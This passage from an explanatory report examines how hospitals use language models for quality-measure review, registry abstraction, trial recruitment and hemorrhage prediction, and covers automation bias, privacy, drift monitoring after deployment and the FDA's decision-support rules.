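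A randomized trial of 66 emergency physicians tested a faster process. The small open model Llama 3.1 8B judged every eligible case three times at discharge, and the majority answer counted. Half of the physicians received an email about each of their cases, with the reason for any failure. The other half received feedback only if a case fell into the CMS sample.

Physicians with fast feedback met the measure in 145 of 175 cases (82.9 percent), and those without it in 82 of 117 (70.1 percent). The estimated improvement was 13 percentage points, with an interval from 2.5 to 23.4. Most of it came from one step, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which physicians missed in 3 of 180 cases with feedback and 16 of 121 without. But a physician can also pass this step by writing down why the patient should not have the full dose. The share of patients who received that much fluid was 74.0 percent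 with feedback and 66.7 percent without, a difference that could be chance. Much of the gain may therefore be better documentation. Deaths within 30 days (13.9 percent with feedback, 10.7 percent without) and admissions to intensive care did not differ significantly either.

The trial tested quick feedback more than the model's accuracy. Three experienced reviewers checked every case and made the final decision. The model's answers matched their decisions in 92 percent of cases, while marking every case as compliant would have matched in about 78 percent. One reviewer also phoned some of the physicians in the feedback group, so he knew which group they were in. Outside the trial, the San Diego system now prepares its SEP-1 reports using a model whose answers people check, instead of a contractor.

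Models have a similar use in registries, which collect standard facts about every patient with a condition. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested models on reports of procedures that remove clots from the brain after a stroke. When experts settled the disagreements, the models' answers matched the experts' reading more closely than non-expert annotators' answers did, though all the reports came from one health system. In their small study of pain scores, Schwartz and colleagues put the reduction in abstraction time at more than 90 percent.

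On measures that count complications, a hospital that gets better at finding them will appear to have more. For example, if the hospital with 150 hemorrhages in 5,000 births used billing codes with the sensitivity and specificity that Walther and colleagues measured in Switzerland (38.2 and 99.4 percent), the codes would mark 57 real hemorrhages and 29 false ones, a rate of 1.7 percent. If the hospital had the same number of births and hemorrhages the next year, but switched to Flan-T5 and had reviewers confirm each flag, it would report 132 hemorrhages. Its reported rate would be 2.6 percent, about 50 percent higher than the year before.

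The hospital would also look worse than a neighbor that still used codes, and if payment depended on the rate, it would lose money because it had found more cases. To avoid misleading anyone, it could run both methods for a year and publish both figures, or rerun the new method on older notes. Neither step would correct for changes in how doctors document conditions. A count that depends less on documentation, such as transfusions, can help detect those changes. When recorded hemorrhages tripled at Blosser and colleagues' hospitals, transfusions did not rise.

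### Recruiting patients for trials

Trial coordinators usually check each patient's record by hand against a list of entry criteria. When a model screens the records first, a false positive takes a coordinator a few minutes to rule out, but an eligible patient whom the model rejects never hears about the trial. A model used for recruitment therefore needs high sensitivity, and the patients it misses should not come mostly from one group.

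Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes a randomized test of AI screening for a heart failure trial. Researchers assigned 4,476 patients to manual screening or to RECTIFIER, a language model system that reads notes and other parts of the record. Staff then briefly reviewed only the charts RECTIFIER judged eligible. Over the same period, the AI-assisted process identified 458 eligible patients and the manual process 284. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports these as 20.4 percent of the AI-assisted group and 12.7 percent of the manual group.

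The navigators who then phoned the patients did not know which method had selected each one. They enrolled 35 patients from the AI group and 19 from the manual group. In each group, about 7 percent of eligible patients enrolled, so the extra patients in the AI group seem to have been as suitable as the rest. According to the press release, AI could almost halve the time needed to fill a trial. But with so few enrollments, the true ratio of AI to manual enrollment could be anywhere from about 1.05 to 3.2. Three of the researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

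Results for single criteria look better than results for whole patients. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, a review, reports that a system called TrialGPT judged 87.3 percent of individual criteria correctly. If a trial had ten criteria and the errors were independent, TrialGPT would judge all ten correctly for only about one patient in four. One criterion wrongly judged "not met" is enough to exclude a patient. The review also reports that TrialGPT cut screening time by 42.6 percent in a user study, but that nobody has yet shown the same savings in routine work.

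*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* compared three models on 341 pairs of patients and trials. Mistral-7B, a small open model, had a sensitivity of 92.2 percent, ahead of GPT-4.5 (83.9 percent) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (83.3 percent). That is encouraging for hospitals that want to run their own model. But small models tend to answer yes too often, so a hospital should also compare how many flagged cases its staff would have to review.

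### Predicting hemorrhage before labor

A warning of hemorrhage before the birth could change care, for example by prompting staff to have blood ready. Woo and colleagues tried to predict hemorrhage from records that ended three days before the woman came in to deliver. They trained their models on 15,399 deliveries from 2016 to 2019 and tested them once on 4,593 from January 2020 to October 2021. Splitting by date is stricter than splitting at random because the models have to work despite changes in practice, including those of the pandemic.

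The team fine-tuned a language model both to make predictions directly and to extract facts, so this work was not zero-shot. A conventional classifier then combined the extracted facts with structured data.

| Method | AUROC on the later deliveries |
|---|---|
| Direct prediction from notes | 0.79–0.80 |
| Extracted facts plus structured data | 0.76–0.78 |
| Structured data alone | 0.65–0.71 |

The notes clearly added information, and the extracted facts captured most of it. But AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not measure how many women an alert would flag or how many of those women would bleed.

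The next table estimates them for a hospital with 5,000 births and 365 hemorrhages a year, based on the 7.3 percent rate in Woo and colleagues' cohort. It assumes that scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for women who hemorrhage and one for women who don't.

| AUROC and threshold | Women flagged | Hemorrhages caught | Hemorrhages missed | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, flagging 10% of women who won't bleed | 571 | 108 | 257 | 5.3 |
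| 0.80, flagging 10% of women who won't bleed | 633 | 169 | 196 | 3.7 |
| 0.80, catching 80% of hemorrhages | 1,978 | 292 | 73 | 6.8 |

With the stricter threshold, even the better model misses more than half of the hemorrhages. With the looser one, it flags 40 percent of all women, and staff may stop responding to the flags. Either threshold could be worthwhile if the response is easy and low-risk, such as an extra check of the blood bank sample, but not if it is a drug with side effects.

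Identifying women whom staff already know to be at risk also raises a model's AUROC. The strongest predictors from the notes were a pregnancy with twins or more, a previous cesarean and a previous hemorrhage, which obstetricians already look for. To judge an alert, a hospital would need to know how many of the women flagged would otherwise have had no extra preparation.

Woo and colleagues did not test calibration or compare patient groups, citing their sample size. Their models included race and ethnicity, though they say deployed tools should mostly leave these out. They warn that doctors who want an intervention for a patient might learn to write notes that trigger it. No clinician received a prediction during the study, so the effect of the predictions on care is unknown.

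### Human review and overreliance

Human review doesn't remove all of the model's errors. People tend to trust automated suggestions too much, which is called automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no advice appeared. Reviewing flagged charts can catch wrong suggestions but not missing ones, and showing suggestions can make people more likely to overlook what the model missed, as in Levy and colleagues' annotation experiment.

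Reviewers also leave some wrong answers in place. In the study by Neuse and colleagues, 11 percent of the values were still wrong after clinicians had corrected the model's output. A hospital can measure overreliance by mixing a few known errors into the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. It can also have someone read a random sample of charts without seeing the model's answers.

Urgency makes overreliance worse because staff have no time to look for contrary evidence. A coordinator reading a chart for a trial can spend ten minutes on it, but a midwife responding to a hemorrhage alarm can't.

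### Patient privacy

A discharge summary identifies the patient and describes her care, so a hospital must control where the text goes. Running an open model on its own computers keeps the notes within the hospital, but the hospital still has to protect the output, since a quotation that supports an answer is also patient information.

Hospitals can also contract for a cloud service that they have approved for patient data. Sivaraman and colleagues did this for their cancer projects, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini through a privacy-compliant service, and built their software so that a local model could replace it.

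Another option is to remove names, dates and other identifiers before sending the text out. *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* did this for 1,734 breast cancer records from five hospitals before processing them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But de-identification can remove information that the task needs. Sivaraman and colleagues found their de-identified notes less reliable because the software had often deleted important dates. For postpartum hemorrhage, missing dates would make it harder to tell a hemorrhage after this birth from one after an earlier birth, or to apply a 24-hour limit.

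### Monitoring after deployment

A hospital has to keep checking the model's results, because new note styles and new model versions can change them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models that grade other models' output, recommends logging every answer, recording the version in use, checking for drift and revalidating periodically. It also suggests running the model in a "silent mode" before launch, in which it processes real cases but nobody sees the results. For hemorrhage, this would let the hospital measure PPV at its own prevalence before anyone acted on a flag.

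Reviewers who read every flag can measure PPV, but they cannot see a fall in sensitivity. Suppose Flan-T5's sensitivity at the example hospital drops from 0.88 to 0.60 after a new note template. The number of confirmed hemorrhages would fall from 132 to 90 a year and the reported rate from 2.6 to 1.8 percent, which would look like an improvement in care.

Random checks would detect the drop only slowly. If reviewers read 50 unflagged summaries a month, they would find about two missed hemorrhages a year before the new note template and about eight a year after it. Comparing the model's monthly count with transfusion records or pharmacy records of carboprost would probably reveal the drop sooner, because the template doesn't affect those records.

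Some hospitals track whether clinicians accept a language model's answers. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed 4.5 months of live use of a model inside a record system and measured its performance by clinicians' feedback on each query. It argues that benchmark scores are often a poor guide to performance in use. Acceptance shows whether people find a tool useful, but clinicians who trust the model too much will also accept wrong answers.

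### The FDA's position on decision-support software

In the United States, the FDA regulates some of this software as medical devices. Its current guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), took its present form on January 29, 2026, and is not legally binding. It interprets a 2016 law under which software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitoring equipment.
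2. It displays or analyzes medical information, which includes discharge summaries.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software.

A model that reads notes can easily meet the first two conditions, but an alarm for hemorrhage on a labor ward would probably fail the others. The FDA gives the example of software that detects stroke or sepsis from patient information and alerts staff. It treats this software as a device because the alarm gives a specific, urgent diagnosis. The FDA does not think professionals have time to check the basis of such advice.

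It is less clear whether the device rules would apply to a risk estimate made days before labor. FDA does not intend to enforce them for software that predicts future heart problems from established factors such as smoking and blood pressure. It does intend to enforce them if the software predicts an event within 24 hours or uses genetic data of unproven relevance. Unlike their direct model, Woo and colleagues' classifier shows which facts it used, so a doctor could review them. But the classifier also gave weight to levocetirizine, an allergy drug with no established link to hemorrhage, so it might still count as a device. Counting last year's hemorrhages for a quality report involves no recommendation about a patient and seems to fall outside the guidance.

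According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), FDA in 2022 expected exempt software to offer more than one option, but it now tolerates a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate and no longer rules out all risk scores. Cooley also points out that FDA supports its concern about automation bias with one 2004 article, published by an aerospace institute.

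The rules for generative AI, which includes language models, are not yet settled. In August, FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess the risk of generative AI devices, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), an industry response, supports the paper's proposal to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. By that standard, a model that selects charts for a reviewer would be low risk, and one that orders a transfusion would be high risk. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that FDA aims to draft guidance on generative AI within the 2027 fiscal year and to finalize its guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime.

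Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate regulatory framework for models that academic medical centers develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.
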